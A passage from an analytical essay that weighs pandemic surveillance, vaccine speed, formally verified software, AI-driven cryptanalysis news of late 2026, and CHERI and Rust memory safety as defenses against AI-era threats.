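Norovirus is cheaper to find because it spreads through feces and is therefore abundant in sewage. Enrichment uses molecular probes to capture about 40 known respiratory viruses before sequencing. This greatly reduces the cost, but only for viruses the probes match, so the second row is a better guide to the cost of finding a truly new respiratory virus. Child, Airey and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of metagenomic and targeted methods for sequencing human pathogenic viruses*, also found that sequencing everything was too insensitive to track viruses in detail, while enrichment worked much better.

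Grimm and colleagues attribute the wide ranges partly to the sewers, where storm water dilutes human waste, and partly to laboratory methods, which researchers can improve. They had too little data to say much about rarer viruses.

CASPER is the largest American network of this kind. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) reports that it covers 27 sites and 13 million people, about 4% of the US population, with around a billion read pairs per sample. If CASPER were as sensitive as the two better studies in the cost estimates, one such sample a week would detect a Covid-like virus after very roughly 0.4% to 1.7% of local people had caught it.

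CASPER sometimes does far better. SecureBio reports that CASPER detected measles from a single case in an area of more than a million people, and it has since detected measles 21 times. But SecureBio acknowledges that nobody knows how many cases CASPER missed, so these detections don't establish its usual sensitivity.

Nasal swabs contain much more of a respiratory virus than sewage does. *Investigating the Sensitivity of Pooled Swab Sampling for Pathogen Early Detection* (Grimm and Bradshaw, 2024) modeled a Covid-like virus that 1% of people catch each week. The virus's typical share of sequencing reads was 20 times higher than in sewage for pools of 100 swabs, and 485 times higher for pools of 400. Much of the difference between the pool sizes comes from chance, since about a third of the smaller pools contained no infected person.

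Swab programs can easily miss a virus early in an outbreak, when few people carry it. If one person in 10,000 is carrying a virus, a program needs about 30,000 swabs for a 95% chance of including a carrier. SecureBio's program in Boston had collected 16,000 by March 2026. Testing sewage requires more sequencing, but it covers everyone who uses the sewer system.

Grimm's *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* proposes a national system that samples both travelers and aircraft wastewater. Swabbing international travelers at 20 American airports would cost $44 million and detect a new respiratory virus before 0.015% of air travelers had caught it. Testing aircraft wastewater at six airports would cost $10 million and detect other pathogens before 0.04% of air travelers had caught them. Another $26 million would pay for sequencing samples from patients who tested negative for known diseases.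 The percentages come from simulations, but even if they are several times too optimistic, the system would cost little compared with a pandemic.

### The delay between sample and warning

An outbreak keeps growing while samples wait to be transported and sequenced. Suppose a sample contains enough virus to trigger an alert once 0.2% of a city has caught it, and the outbreak doubles every three days, as Covid did at first. If the result takes two weeks, about 5% of the city will have caught the virus before anyone knows, compared with 0.4% if it takes three days.

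In 2026 SecureBio reported that it took fourteen days to turn a sample into a result, although CASPER returned a result for one measles sample in seven days in March. The OpenAI Foundation has granted SecureBio $17.2 million to cut its time from sample to result to three days, raise its output to 80 billion read pairs a week and extend swab collection to three more cities. SecureBio expects most of the gain to come from better transport, automation and data processing rather than new science, which makes the target believable.

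The US government has proposed a Biothreat Radar that would detect new pathogens within 24 hours. But warnings help only if someone acts on them. A health expert interviewed for the Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026) thought the technology was "out in front of public health's resources and expertise". A local health director who receives a report of an unusual genetic sequence needs to know how likely it is to be a false alarm and what closing schools would achieve.

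### A slow, silent pathogen

Doctors usually discover a new disease when patients fall ill in an unusual way. This method fails if a virus spreads for years before it causes symptoms. HIV had been spreading among people for decades when American doctors described the first cases of AIDS in 1981. *Detection of Asymptomatically Spreading Pathogens* concludes that we probably wouldn't know if something similar were spreading now. The biological weapons in AI 2027 spread quietly in the same way.

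Sequencing has its greatest advantage here because it doesn't depend on anyone feeling ill. *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) compares three triggers for sequencing in a model of a deployed military population: symptom reports, wearable sensor readings and continuous environmental sampling. Environmental sampling detected a Covid-like virus soonest, but its lead was smaller for diseases that spread very easily or almost always cause symptoms.

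Sensitivity is also more valuable when a virus spreads slowly. If each round of infection takes five days, the share of people who have caught a virus rises from 0.01% to 1% in about 21 days when R is 3 and 126 days when R is 1.2. A system that detects the virus at 0.01% instead of 1% therefore gives about three more weeks of warning for the faster virus and four more months for the slower one. Grimm and Bradshaw also expect swabs to work better against a slow virus that people shed for a long time.

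A silent virus could still go undetected if it left little trace in the samples. In the sewage data that Grimm and colleagues used, influenza A did not appear without enrichment, although infections were rare at the time. SecureBio is therefore studying blood donations as another source of samples. Even if monitoring detected the virus, officials would have an engineered sequence but no patients, and they might hesitate to spend billions on a vaccine.

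### How vaccine platforms save time

A vaccine exposes the immune system to a harmless version or piece of a pathogen, usually a protein from its surface. A platform is a way of making vaccines that stays largely the same from one disease to the next, so developers need to change only the piece of the pathogen.

| Platform | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| mRNA | Fat droplets carry instructions, and the recipient's cells make the protein | Developers can design a new version in days | Usually needs very cold storage |
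| Viral vector | A harmless virus carries the gene for the protein into cells | Often keeps in an ordinary refrigerator | Factories must grow the virus in living cells |
| Protein | Yeast or other cells make the protein in a factory | Familiar and easy to store | Setting up production of a new protein takes longer |

Open-source vaccines, whose designers publish the recipe, can use any of these platforms. Buterin's fund Balvi has supported PopVax, an Indian company that develops mRNA vaccines, and RaDVaC, a group of volunteers who published a design for a nasal Covid vaccine in 2020 and took it themselves. RaDVaC moved fast, but nobody ran a large trial to find out whether its vaccine worked. Corbevax, a protein vaccine that researchers in Texas shared without a patent, reached the public, but Indian regulators didn't authorize it until December 2021.

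Testing the fastest Covid vaccines took much longer than designing them. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on January 11, 2020. Moderna settled on its vaccine design two days later, finished its first batch for trials on February 7 and gave the first volunteer a dose on March 16. Britain authorized the first thoroughly tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on December 2, 326 days after the sequence appeared. The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years, for mumps.

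Testing took most of those 326 days. Pfizer's main trial enrolled about 43,000 people and could not show whether the vaccine worked until enough of them had caught Covid. The final analysis used 170 cases. Such trials take longer when fewer people catch the disease, so successful hardening would delay the proof that a vaccine works. Regulators would have to accept indirect evidence, such as antibody levels known to give protection.

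### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021 the G7 countries endorsed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready for authorization and large-scale production within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine research, leads the vaccine effort. The plan depends on doing much of the work beforehand. Scientists would develop and test a prototype vaccine for each dangerous family of viruses, hospitals would prepare trials, and factories would stay ready to switch products.

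Preparation can save a lot of time. In early 2025, doctors in Uganda began a trial of a vaccine against Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola virus, four days after the government declared an outbreak. In 2024, Rwanda started giving people an experimental Marburg vaccine nine days into its own outbreak. In both cases the doses already existed, but the outbreaks were too small to show whether the vaccines worked.

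Faster vaccines would probably have saved millions of lives during Covid. In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) estimate that the vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year, based on officially reported deaths. In a 2024 study, Gregory Barnsley and colleagues estimate that if the 100 Days Mission had existed, it would have saved another 8.3 million lives, or 11 million with more factories and stronger health systems. Their main scenario assumes that governments still imposed the same restrictions, so it estimates how much vaccines add when other measures are already slowing the virus.

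A vaccine ready on day 100 would also protect few people at first. Even at the 2021 peak of roughly 40 million doses a day, giving everyone two doses would take more than a year. Watson and colleagues note that, because of shortages, the world missed its targets of vaccinating 20% and then 40% of people in every country by the end of 2021.

Funding has become less certain, especially in the United States. In 2025 the health department canceled awards worth up to $766 million for Moderna's pandemic flu vaccine, then began closing 22 other mRNA projects worth almost $500 million. That December, CEPI committed up to $54 million to take the flu vaccine through its final trial. The cuts affect mRNA, the fastest of the three platforms, and a government can't rebuild trained teams and working factories in the first 100 days of an outbreak.

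### Twenty rounds of infection

With five days between infections, 100 days allows 20 rounds of infection. The table shows how many new cases one initial case would lead to in the last round if there were always people left to infect and nobody changed their behavior.

| R | After 30 days | After 100 days | After 326 days, as for Covid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 729 | 3.5 billion | More than everyone alive |
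| 1.5 | 11 | 3,325 | More than everyone alive |
| 1.2 | 3 | 38 | About 140,000 |

Real outbreaks slow down long before they reach 3.5 billion new cases in five days, but a virus with an R of 3 could still infect most of the world before anyone had a vaccine, even if the 100 Days Mission worked perfectly. If R were 1.2, doctors could realistically trace and vaccinate the contacts of all 38 infected people.

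The count also starts from a single case, but monitoring systems will rarely find the first case. If 1,000 people have the virus when the 100 days begin, all the numbers are 1,000 times larger. The last round would then bring 38,000 new cases at an R of 1.2 and 3.3 million at an R of 1.5. The larger figure would be a disaster, but almost everyone would still be left to protect.

Rapid vaccines therefore depend on earlier hardening. Reducing R from 3 to 1.5 makes the last round about a million times smaller, far more than any plausible improvement in detection could achieve. The care-home trials of air cleaning suggest that it would divide R by only about 1.1, to 2.7, which would still allow about 420 million new cases in the last round. A defender would need much better air cleaning, or masks and isolation as well, which have to start quickly and last until the vaccines arrive. Early detection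 helps there too, because people can't isolate from a disease they don't know about.

### From outbreak to vaccine in a month

Part of Buterin's hope is already realistic. Moderna made its first trial batch within a month of the sequence's publication, and better tools should speed up design further. Self-administered vaccines are also realistic, since American regulators allowed people to give themselves a nasal flu vaccine at home in 2024.

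A tested vaccine for the general public is much harder to produce. Even with a three-day warning and a two-day design, researchers would need about two weeks after the first injections to see how volunteers' immune systems responded. That leaves 11 days to make the trial doses, check the results and produce vaccine around the world, but Moderna took 25 days just to make its first batch. Recipients would then need another week or two to develop protection. AI could shorten the design and the paperwork, but it can't make volunteers produce antibodies much faster.

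A month is more plausible if scientists have already tested a prototype vaccine for the new virus's family and regulators agree in advance to accept a modified version without another trial. Regulators already do something similar for the yearly flu vaccine. An attacker could try to get around this by choosing a virus from an unusual family. Local production is also unproven, because hospitals would need pure ingredients, sterile equipment and staff who could check each batch.

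Buterin's 2042 story is more cautious than his promise of a month, since the vaccine plays no part in ending the outbreak.

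## Proofs and attack tests: formally verified software

Formal verification means having a computer check a mathematical proof that a program or chip meets its specification, an exact written statement of what it must and must not do. Such a proof can rule out whole classes of attack on a program, including attacks nobody has thought of, whereas air filters and vaccines only make infection less likely. Much of Buterin's confidence in cyber defense comes from this technique.

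### A program that moves money

Suppose a bank's specification has a single rule, that no transfer may create money. In other words, the total of all balances after a transfer must not exceed the total before it. A programmer writes four steps:

1. Read the sender's balance, a, and the recipient's balance, b.
2. If a is smaller than the amount, stop.
3. Set the sender's balance to a − amount.
4. Set the recipient's balance to b + amount.

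In a test, Alice has 100 and sends 30 to Bob, who has 50. They end up with 70 and 80, so the total is still 150. Thousands of similar tests would also pass.

A proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq), accepts the program only if someone supplies a proof that the rule holds in every case. If the program stops at step 2, nothing changes. If the accounts are different, the total changes by −amount + amount = 0. But if Alice sends 30 to herself, step 3 sets her balance to 70 and step 4 sets it to 130. The program has created money, so no valid proof exists. The programmer discovers the bug while trying to write one, and can fix it by reading b after step 3 instead of before.

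If the two balances, a and b, and the amount are 64-bit numbers, a single pair of accounts has 2^192 possible inputs, or about 6 × 10^57, far too many to test. A proof covers all of them by treating a, b and the amount as symbols, as in school algebra.

The corrected program still lets Alice take money from Bob. If she sends him −30, she gains 30 and he loses 30. The program still meets its specification because the total doesn't change and the bank forgot to require that amounts be positive.

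A proof assistant's checker is small and accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it. This partly answers Kokotajlo's objection that defenders may have no AI they can trust. Defenders could use a proof written by a hostile AI, as long as they understood the specification and the checker had no flaw the AI could exploit.

### A kernel, a compiler and a helicopter

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. If it works, an intruder who takes over one program can't get into the others. Gerwin Klein and colleagues, in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), proved that its 8,700 lines of C code do what their specification requires. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took some 20 person-years, though almost half of that went into reusable tools and libraries. Testing had found 16 defects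 in the C code, and the proof exposed another 144. Later proofs showed that a program can't change data without permission, or read it except perhaps through clues such as timing.

At the same rate, verifying the Linux kernel's roughly 40 million lines would take about 90,000 person-years. Defenders with little time must therefore either verify a small core or make proofs much less laborious.

CompCert, a project led by Xavier Leroy in France, is a verified compiler. A compiler translates source code into machine code, and a faulty one can introduce bugs into a correct program. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested many compilers on randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. They found a few in parts of CompCert that no proof covered. They tested a later version of CompCert for about six years of computer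 time and found no program that it translated wrongly. It was the only compiler they tested in which they found no such errors.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested verified software against attackers in its HACMS program, which began in 2012. One test vehicle was Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers rebuilt parts of its software on seL4 and other verified components but left much of the older code unverified. In 2015 DARPA gave a red team (hackers hired to attack a system) control of one noncritical part of the onboard computer and six weeks to try to reach the rest of the system. The team could not break out of that part or disrupt the flight controls.

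This result is impressive because the attackers started inside the system and the engineers had not verified everything. But the test involved one red team working for six weeks without AI like today's.

### Where verified systems failed

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reported 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, which are programs that keep several computers in agreement. Some could make servers crash or return wrong answers. Eleven were in unverified code that connected the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The team found none in the protocols that the proofs covered.

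Failures of verified systems fall into four types:

| Cause | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete specification | In 2017, researchers broke the standard Wi-Fi security protocol without contradicting an earlier proof about it, because the proof did not cover when a device should install a key | Independent reviewers, and tests of the specification itself |
| Unverified parts | The connecting code in the three distributed systems | Verifying more code, or isolating the rest as seL4 does |
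| Flawed tools | The two tool bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found | Small checkers, and checking a proof with more than one |
| Physical effects outside the model | Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws disclosed in 2018 that can leak secrets from correct programs | Better hardware, and models that include timing |

*The strengths and limits of formal verification*, by the verification specialists at Cryspen, describes gaps in the proofs for libcrux, the company's library of cryptographic code. Cryspen has not yet verified all of the library, which also relies on components of the Rust compiler that nobody has verified. Cryspen publishes which parts and properties its proofs cover, so users know where to look for problems.

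### Buterin's case for AI-written proofs

Buterin expects AI to remove most of the work of writing proofs. In its summary of his May 18, 2026 blog post, "A shallow dive into formal verification", *AI + Formal Verification* describes programmers producing highly optimized low-level code together with a proof that it matches a high-level specification, so that people would need to read only the specification. *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer* (Inabinet, 2026) reports that the post presents such proofs as one of the most important future tools in cybersecurity.

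The post also covers failures of formal verification. According to a summary on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, in Buterin's examples either only part of the code had been verified or the proof had left out a critical property. He adds that a perfectly proven encryption program can still leak its key through electrical fluctuations. He concludes that verification speeds up an existing trend toward better security but isn't a complete solution.

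By September Buterin was bolder, calling cybersecurity "naturally defense-favoring" once people improve their practices, as quoted in CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto*. He argued that if AI can prove results such as Fermat's Last Theorem and Navier-Stokes (a problem about the equations of fluid flow), it can also prove that a complicated program is secure. He noted that almost 90% of his wealth is in cryptocurrency, which suggests he means it but also gives him a financial interest in being right.

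A good argument for formal verification is that, although AI is helping both attackers and defenders find bugs faster, no attacker, however capable, can find a bug that a proof has ruled out.

The comparison with famous theorems is weaker. There is no agreed statement of what makes a program secure, whereas mathematicians know exactly what Fermat's Last Theorem states. AI also can't prove that an insecure program is secure, so owners would have to repair or replace most existing software before verifying it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* reported in December that nobody had yet verified the AI-assisted work on Navier-Stokes.

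Buterin concedes much of this. Security involves many different risks, including forged messages, compromised servers and leaked keys, and he says a definition of it can run to more than a thousand lines and still miss something important. He proposes verifying whole programs instead of only the parts that seem critical, and verifying operating systems and hardware as well. That would deal with unverified parts, but it wouldn't reveal a property that everyone forgot to specify.

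A long specification is still much easier to review than the millions of lines of code it may govern. Many products can share one specification, so reviewers can concentrate on it, although any omission would then affect every product. Hirai (2026), in *Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs*, recommends starting with programming languages that take only a few pages to describe, because people can then compare the formal definitions with what they already know.

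### How well AI writes proofs and specifications

In early 2025, AI had trouble writing both specifications and proofs. *Verina*, a benchmark by Zhe Ye and colleagues, contains 189 programming problems in Lean. Given one attempt at each task, the best model they tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote a correct and complete specification for about half of the problems but a valid proof for fewer than one in twenty.

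Results were better in languages that automate more of the proof. For *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave AI models more than 12,000 formal specifications and asked them to write a program and a proof for each. The models succeeded on 82% in Dafny, a language in which a solver fills in many of the proof steps, but on only 27% in Lean.

Benchmark problems are usually short, so tests on real systems are more informative. *VeruSAGE* (2025) collected 849 proof tasks from eight verified systems written in Rust. The best combination of model and software tools completed more than 80% of them. It also completed more than 90% of a separate set of tasks that human experts had not yet finished, so it can't simply have memorized the answers. In 2026, a team reported that a small model called AutoReal-Prover proved about 52% of 660 theorems from the seL4 project. Larger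 models have improved quickly since the 2025 tests, so those figures probably understate what AI can do now.

Writing proofs may also help AI find bugs. Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, reported that leading models often missed bugs in ordinary review but found them when asked to prove real C++ code correct. Backlist's *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026) repeats the company's own claim, which lacks figures. The claim is still plausible because attempting a proof requires the model to consider every case, as in the bank example.

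Low success rates are a much smaller problem for proofs than for specifications. If a proof is wrong, the checker rejects it and the AI can try again, so the failure wastes only computing time. But the checker can't detect whether a specification leaves out something people care about. Defenders will therefore still need people to decide what to prove, even if proofs become very easy to produce.

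### The encryption scare of late 2026

Some proofs also depend on unproven mathematical assumptions. For example, a proof about an encrypted messaging program may show that nobody can read the messages without the key, as long as a certain mathematical problem is too hard to solve. Cryptographers believe such problems are hard because many skilled people have failed to solve them, and AI systems are now trying too.

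In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use. In October, Buterin warned that lattices, the basis of many newer schemes, could "take serious hits" from two years of AI mathematics, according to The Block's *'Don't rush anything'* (2026).

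Rumors then spread in November that an AI company had broken RSA, which protects much of the internet and relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert, wrote on his blog that he had heard many such rumors, but later struck out the comment. The four papers Anthropic published on November 30 were about lattices, not RSA.

A lattice is a regular grid of points, and the lattices used in cryptography have hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point closest to a given position seems to be extremely hard without a secret description of the grid. The US standards ML-KEM (for agreeing on secret keys) and ML-DSA (for digital signatures) use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make them efficient. They are meant to replace RSA and similar schemes before quantum computers can break them.

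Anthropic's main paper describes a quantum algorithm that solves some structured-lattice problems faster than any earlier method once the problems are large enough. For example, a step count of 2^1000 × n^2 grows far more slowly than one of 2^n, but it is smaller only when n exceeds about 1,020.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, formed by 21 leading cryptographers, checked what the result means at the sizes used in practice. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that attacking even the smallest versions of the two standards this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with over 300 digits. The attack is much slower than methods cryptographers already knew. The group expects improvements but doesn't know whether they will ever threaten real systems.

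Anthropic also released machine-checked Lean proofs of the paper's main claims, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*. The proofs can establish how the attack's running time grows, but not that anyone could carry it out. Knodel (2026) argues more generally in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that a verified proof doesn't necessarily have the security implications people attribute to it.

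Reactions ranged from relief to contempt. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes a crypto executive's verdict in its title, but Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices, which are less efficient. Buterin's description of the attack as "for now galactic, but nevertheless serious", reported in CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic’s Lattice Papers*, seems a fair summary.

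The public knows less about a second set of findings. On December 2, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) note in *Feds* that the National Security Agency (NSA) does not say in its accompanying guidance that any algorithm has been broken. A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from Anthropic's (*NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times).

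Nobody has publicly shown that AI can break widely used encryption. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) said they saw no evidence that it can. But the government's findings remain secret, so outsiders can't judge how serious they are. In The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*, Aaronson said "it would be a miracle" if all of today's cryptography survived AI unscathed.

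### What a broken assumption would do to a proof

If someone broke ML-KEM, a proof that a program implements it correctly would still be valid, but every correct implementation would stop protecting secret data at once. seL4's proofs that programs can't interfere with one another don't assume that any mathematical problem is hard to solve, so a discovery about lattices or factoring wouldn't invalidate them.

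A hybrid scheme reduces the danger by combining two kinds of encryption so that an attacker has to break both. A general advance in AI mathematics might still defeat both at once, so the Cryptography Incident Review Group wants new standards based on more diverse mathematics. Buterin prefers signatures that rely only on hash functions, which scramble data so that it is hard to recover. Such signatures avoid lattices, but hash functions alone can't provide practical public-key encryption.

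Hindustan Times' *AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Fears of a Bitcoin Doomsday* explains that thieves have generally stolen cryptocurrency by exploiting weaknesses outside the cryptography, for example by hacking a company's computers to get its keys. Verified software could prevent some of these thefts, but not those in which an employee hands over the keys.

Replacing a weak encryption scheme also can't protect messages that someone has already copied. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read it later, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. With signatures, a company can prevent the harm by replacing a weak scheme before anyone learns to forge them. If it acts too late, an attacker could disguise malicious code as an official update and replace verified software on every device that trusts the signature.

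## Hardware tests: CHERI and the removal of memory errors

Most of the software people rely on is C and C++ code that has not been mathematically proved correct and contains bugs nobody has found yet. CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) is a processor design that makes many of those bugs useless to an attacker. The University of Cambridge and SRI International, an American research institute, have been developing it since about 2010.

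### Reading past the end of a message

Suppose a server lets customers test their connection by sending a short message, which the server sends back. A customer sends "hello" and states that the message has five letters. The server stores the letters at memory addresses 1000 to 1004, then sends back five letters starting from address 1000.

An attacker also sends "hello" but claims it has 500 letters. If the programmer forgot to check this claim, the server returns whatever is at addresses 1000 to 1499, which may include another customer's password. Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in 2014 in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, worked similarly.

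Writing out of bounds is usually worse than reading out of bounds, because it may let an attacker change which instructions the program runs next and so take it over. In a third kind of error, use-after-free, a program releases a piece of memory but keeps using it after other data has been stored there.

Memory safety means that a program cannot read or write memory it has no right to. C and C++ don't guarantee this because a pointer is normally just an address, with no record of where the data ends, so programmers have to add every check themselves. Moore (2025), in *About CHERI*, cites Microsoft's finding that memory errors made up about 70% of its published security flaws every year from 2006 to 2018.

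The share of memory errors is much lower in some other software. For *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?*, Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues (2026) had an AI model sort about 88,000 reports of bugs and security flaws in seven database systems. The model classed 8% of all the reports and 6% of the published security flaws as memory errors. The researchers treat these figures as rough because they didn't check the model's answers against a reliable set.

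### How a capability stops the read

CHERI replaces the ordinary 64-bit pointer with a capability, which has four main parts:

- the address it currently points to
- bounds, the lowest and highest addresses it may reach
- permissions, such as reading, writing or running code
- a validity tag, a single bit that marks the capability as genuine

The first three fit into 128 bits. The processor keeps the tag separately, where ordinary instructions can't set it. On a CHERI processor, the attack on the server would go like this:

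1. The server asks for five bytes of memory. The memory allocator, which holds a capability for a large region, derives a narrower one that covers only addresses 1000 to 1004.
2. The server starts copying the 500 letters that the attacker asked for. At address 1000, the processor checks the tag, the permissions and the bounds, and allows the read.
3. The next four reads also pass.
4. At address 1005, the processor finds that the address is out of bounds and refuses the read. The operating system normally then stops the program, so the attacker never receives the password.

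Software can derive a narrower capability from a wider one, but never the reverse. If an attacker overwrites a capability with chosen numbers, the processor clears the tag and the result no longer works as a pointer.

This protection depends on software setting narrow bounds. Some programs request one large block of memory and divide it up themselves, and unless programmers adapt them, every piece keeps the bounds of the whole block. The operating system's kernel also starts with capabilities for all memory. In *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found 401 places in CheriBSD, a version of FreeBSD adapted to CHERI, where the kernel converts a physical address into a capability. Developers had narrowed the capability to a single page in only 107 of them.

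Bounds alone don't stop use-after-free, because the old capability still points within its bounds. CHERI systems can deal with this through revocation. They quarantine freed memory, scan for capabilities that point to it and clear their tags, and only then reuse the memory. CheriBSD does this for ordinary programs but not inside its kernel, which frees memory so often that the scans might slow it down too much.

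Capabilities can also split a program into compartments. A web browser might give its image decoder access only to the image file and the space for the finished picture. A malicious image could then crash the decoder, but the browser would keep running and show a "broken image" icon. Without compartments, the same attack might crash the whole browser. CHERI by itself often means that an attack crashes a program instead of taking it over. That is a great improvement for a browser, but a crash could still be dangerous in a hospital ventilator.

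### How many past flaws it would have stopped

The main evidence on CHERI's security value comes from reviewers who went through old flaws and judged whether CHERI would have blocked them. All the percentages in this table are retrospective estimates.

| Software | Flaws reviewed | Share that CHERI would probably have blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft products | Memory errors reported in 2019 | At least two thirds, with other defenses |
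| X11 (draws windows on the screen) | All types | 91% |
| Qt (toolkit for building applications) | All types | 82% |
| KDE (desktop environment) | All types | 43% |
| Image and other supporting libraries | All types | 36%, or 100% with compartments |
| Linux and FreeBSD kernels | All types | 35%, or 61% with revocation |

The Microsoft estimate comes from *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA* (Joly, ElSherei and Amar, 2020). It covers only memory errors, so it can't be compared directly with the others. If 70% of all flaws are memory errors and CHERI stops two thirds of those, it stops about 47% of the total. The CHERI Alliance, an industry group that promotes the design, advertises "up to 70% fewer vulnerabilities" in *Spend Less Time Patching*. At Microsoft's 70% share, CHERI would have to stop every memory error to reach that figure. Joly and colleagues also attacked a CHERI system and found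 techniques that still worked, especially ones that exploited use-after-free errors and confusion between types of data.

The four desktop estimates come from *Assessing the Viability of an Open-Source CHERI Desktop Software Ecosystem* (Watson, Laurie and Richardson, 2021). Robert Watson leads CHERI's development at Cambridge, so the estimates are not independent. The team spent three months adapting desktop software and changed only about 1,600 of roughly six million lines of code (0.026%). But they tested the result only lightly and left out web browsers and office suites.

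The 100% figure for the supporting libraries relies on compartments that the team had only sketched on a whiteboard. KDE's figure is low because many of its serious flaws were logic errors. In some, a program unpacking an archive would overwrite files outside the chosen folder.

Adapting other software takes more work. Jenkinson (2024) puts the share of lines that must change at 0.1–0.25% for web services and 1–2% for kernels and JavaScript engines. One percent of Linux's 40 million lines would be 400,000, though Li and colleagues found that device drivers, which make up most of a kernel, often need only a couple of changes each. They estimate that converting the core of the FreeBSD kernel took seven months.

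Li and colleagues reviewed 439 kernel flaws, with at least two people judging each one. CheriBSD's kernel as it is now would mitigate 35% of them, and it might mitigate 61% if someone makes revocation fast enough. Of the 172 flaws that would remain even then, 62 involved leaked resources, hangs or deliberate shutdowns, which mostly let an attacker stop a machine rather than control it. Another 36 were failures to enforce access rules, which can be as serious as memory errors.

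### What it costs in speed

Arm, the British chip designer, built a prototype CHERI processor called Morello and shipped a limited number of boards from early 2022. Its engineers had only a year to add CHERI to an existing design. *Early performance results from the prototype Morello microarchitecture* (Watson, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) reports that the additions enlarged the processor cores and their caches by less than 6%.

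The slowdown depends heavily on the software and how well engineers tune the chip. The first figure below comes from CTSRD-CHERI's *Initial results*, another edition of the same report, and the database figures come from Meignan--Masson and colleagues.

| Test | Slowdown | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark, full protection | 28% | Measured |
| Same, avoiding a weakness in how Morello predicts jumps | 15% | Measured, with reduced protection |
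| Same, on an improved design | 6% | Measured, with reduced protection |
| Same, on an optimized future chip | 2–3% | Modeled |
| Redis database | 5% | Measured on a Morello board |
| LevelDB database, in memory | 53% | Measured on a Morello board |

Much of the unavoidable slowdown comes from doubling the size of pointers. Fewer pointers then fit in the processor's cache, its small store of fast memory, so programs that constantly follow pointers slow down most. The 2–3% estimate is credible as a target because engineers have identified specific faults in Morello, but it comes from CHERI's own developers, and no one has built that chip, so a company choosing processors today can't buy it. LevelDB's 53% is equally poor evidence of how a mature product would perform.

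### Rust, and a weaker check that already ships

Programmers can also avoid most memory errors by using a memory-safe language such as Rust. Its compiler rejects many dangerous programs before they run, and adds bounds checks where it can't verify that a memory access is in bounds. AdaCore's *Secure by Design Principles* (2026) cites Google's report that memory errors fell from 76% to 24% of Android's vulnerabilities over six years as new development moved to safe languages. In November 2025 Google reported that the share had dropped below 20%.

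Google achieved this without rewriting most of Android's old code, because a disproportionate share of the flaws had been in new code. Other owners of large C and C++ programs could therefore gain a lot within a few years on the processors they already have. But the old code still contains bugs, and AI can search it as thoroughly as new code.

Li and colleagues compared Rust and CHERI on 234 Linux flaws, mostly in device drivers. They estimate that Rust would have blocked 84% of them, and CHERI 70% with revocation and 38% without it. Rust also prevents some errors that CHERI does not catch, such as some that occur when two tasks use the same data at once. Its main disadvantage is that existing programs have to be rewritten. Rust programmers can also switch off some checks in sections marked "unsafe", where CHERI would still enforce bounds. It therefore makes sense to write new code in Rust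 and run old code on CHERI.

Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) is a cheaper hardware check that manufacturers already sell. It gives each small block of memory one of 16 tags and requires a pointer's tag to match that of the memory it accesses. Meignan--Masson and colleagues measured slowdowns of about 10% or less on full databases. Apple has built an enhanced version into iPhones since 2025.

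If MTE's tags are random, a bad pointer has about a 1 in 16 chance of matching, so an attacker who can try 11 times has a better than even chance of getting through. Failed attempts usually crash the program, and defenders may notice the crashes. MTE therefore protects partly by crashing the program under attack, whereas CHERI's bounds check doesn't depend on chance.

### Who has adopted CHERI

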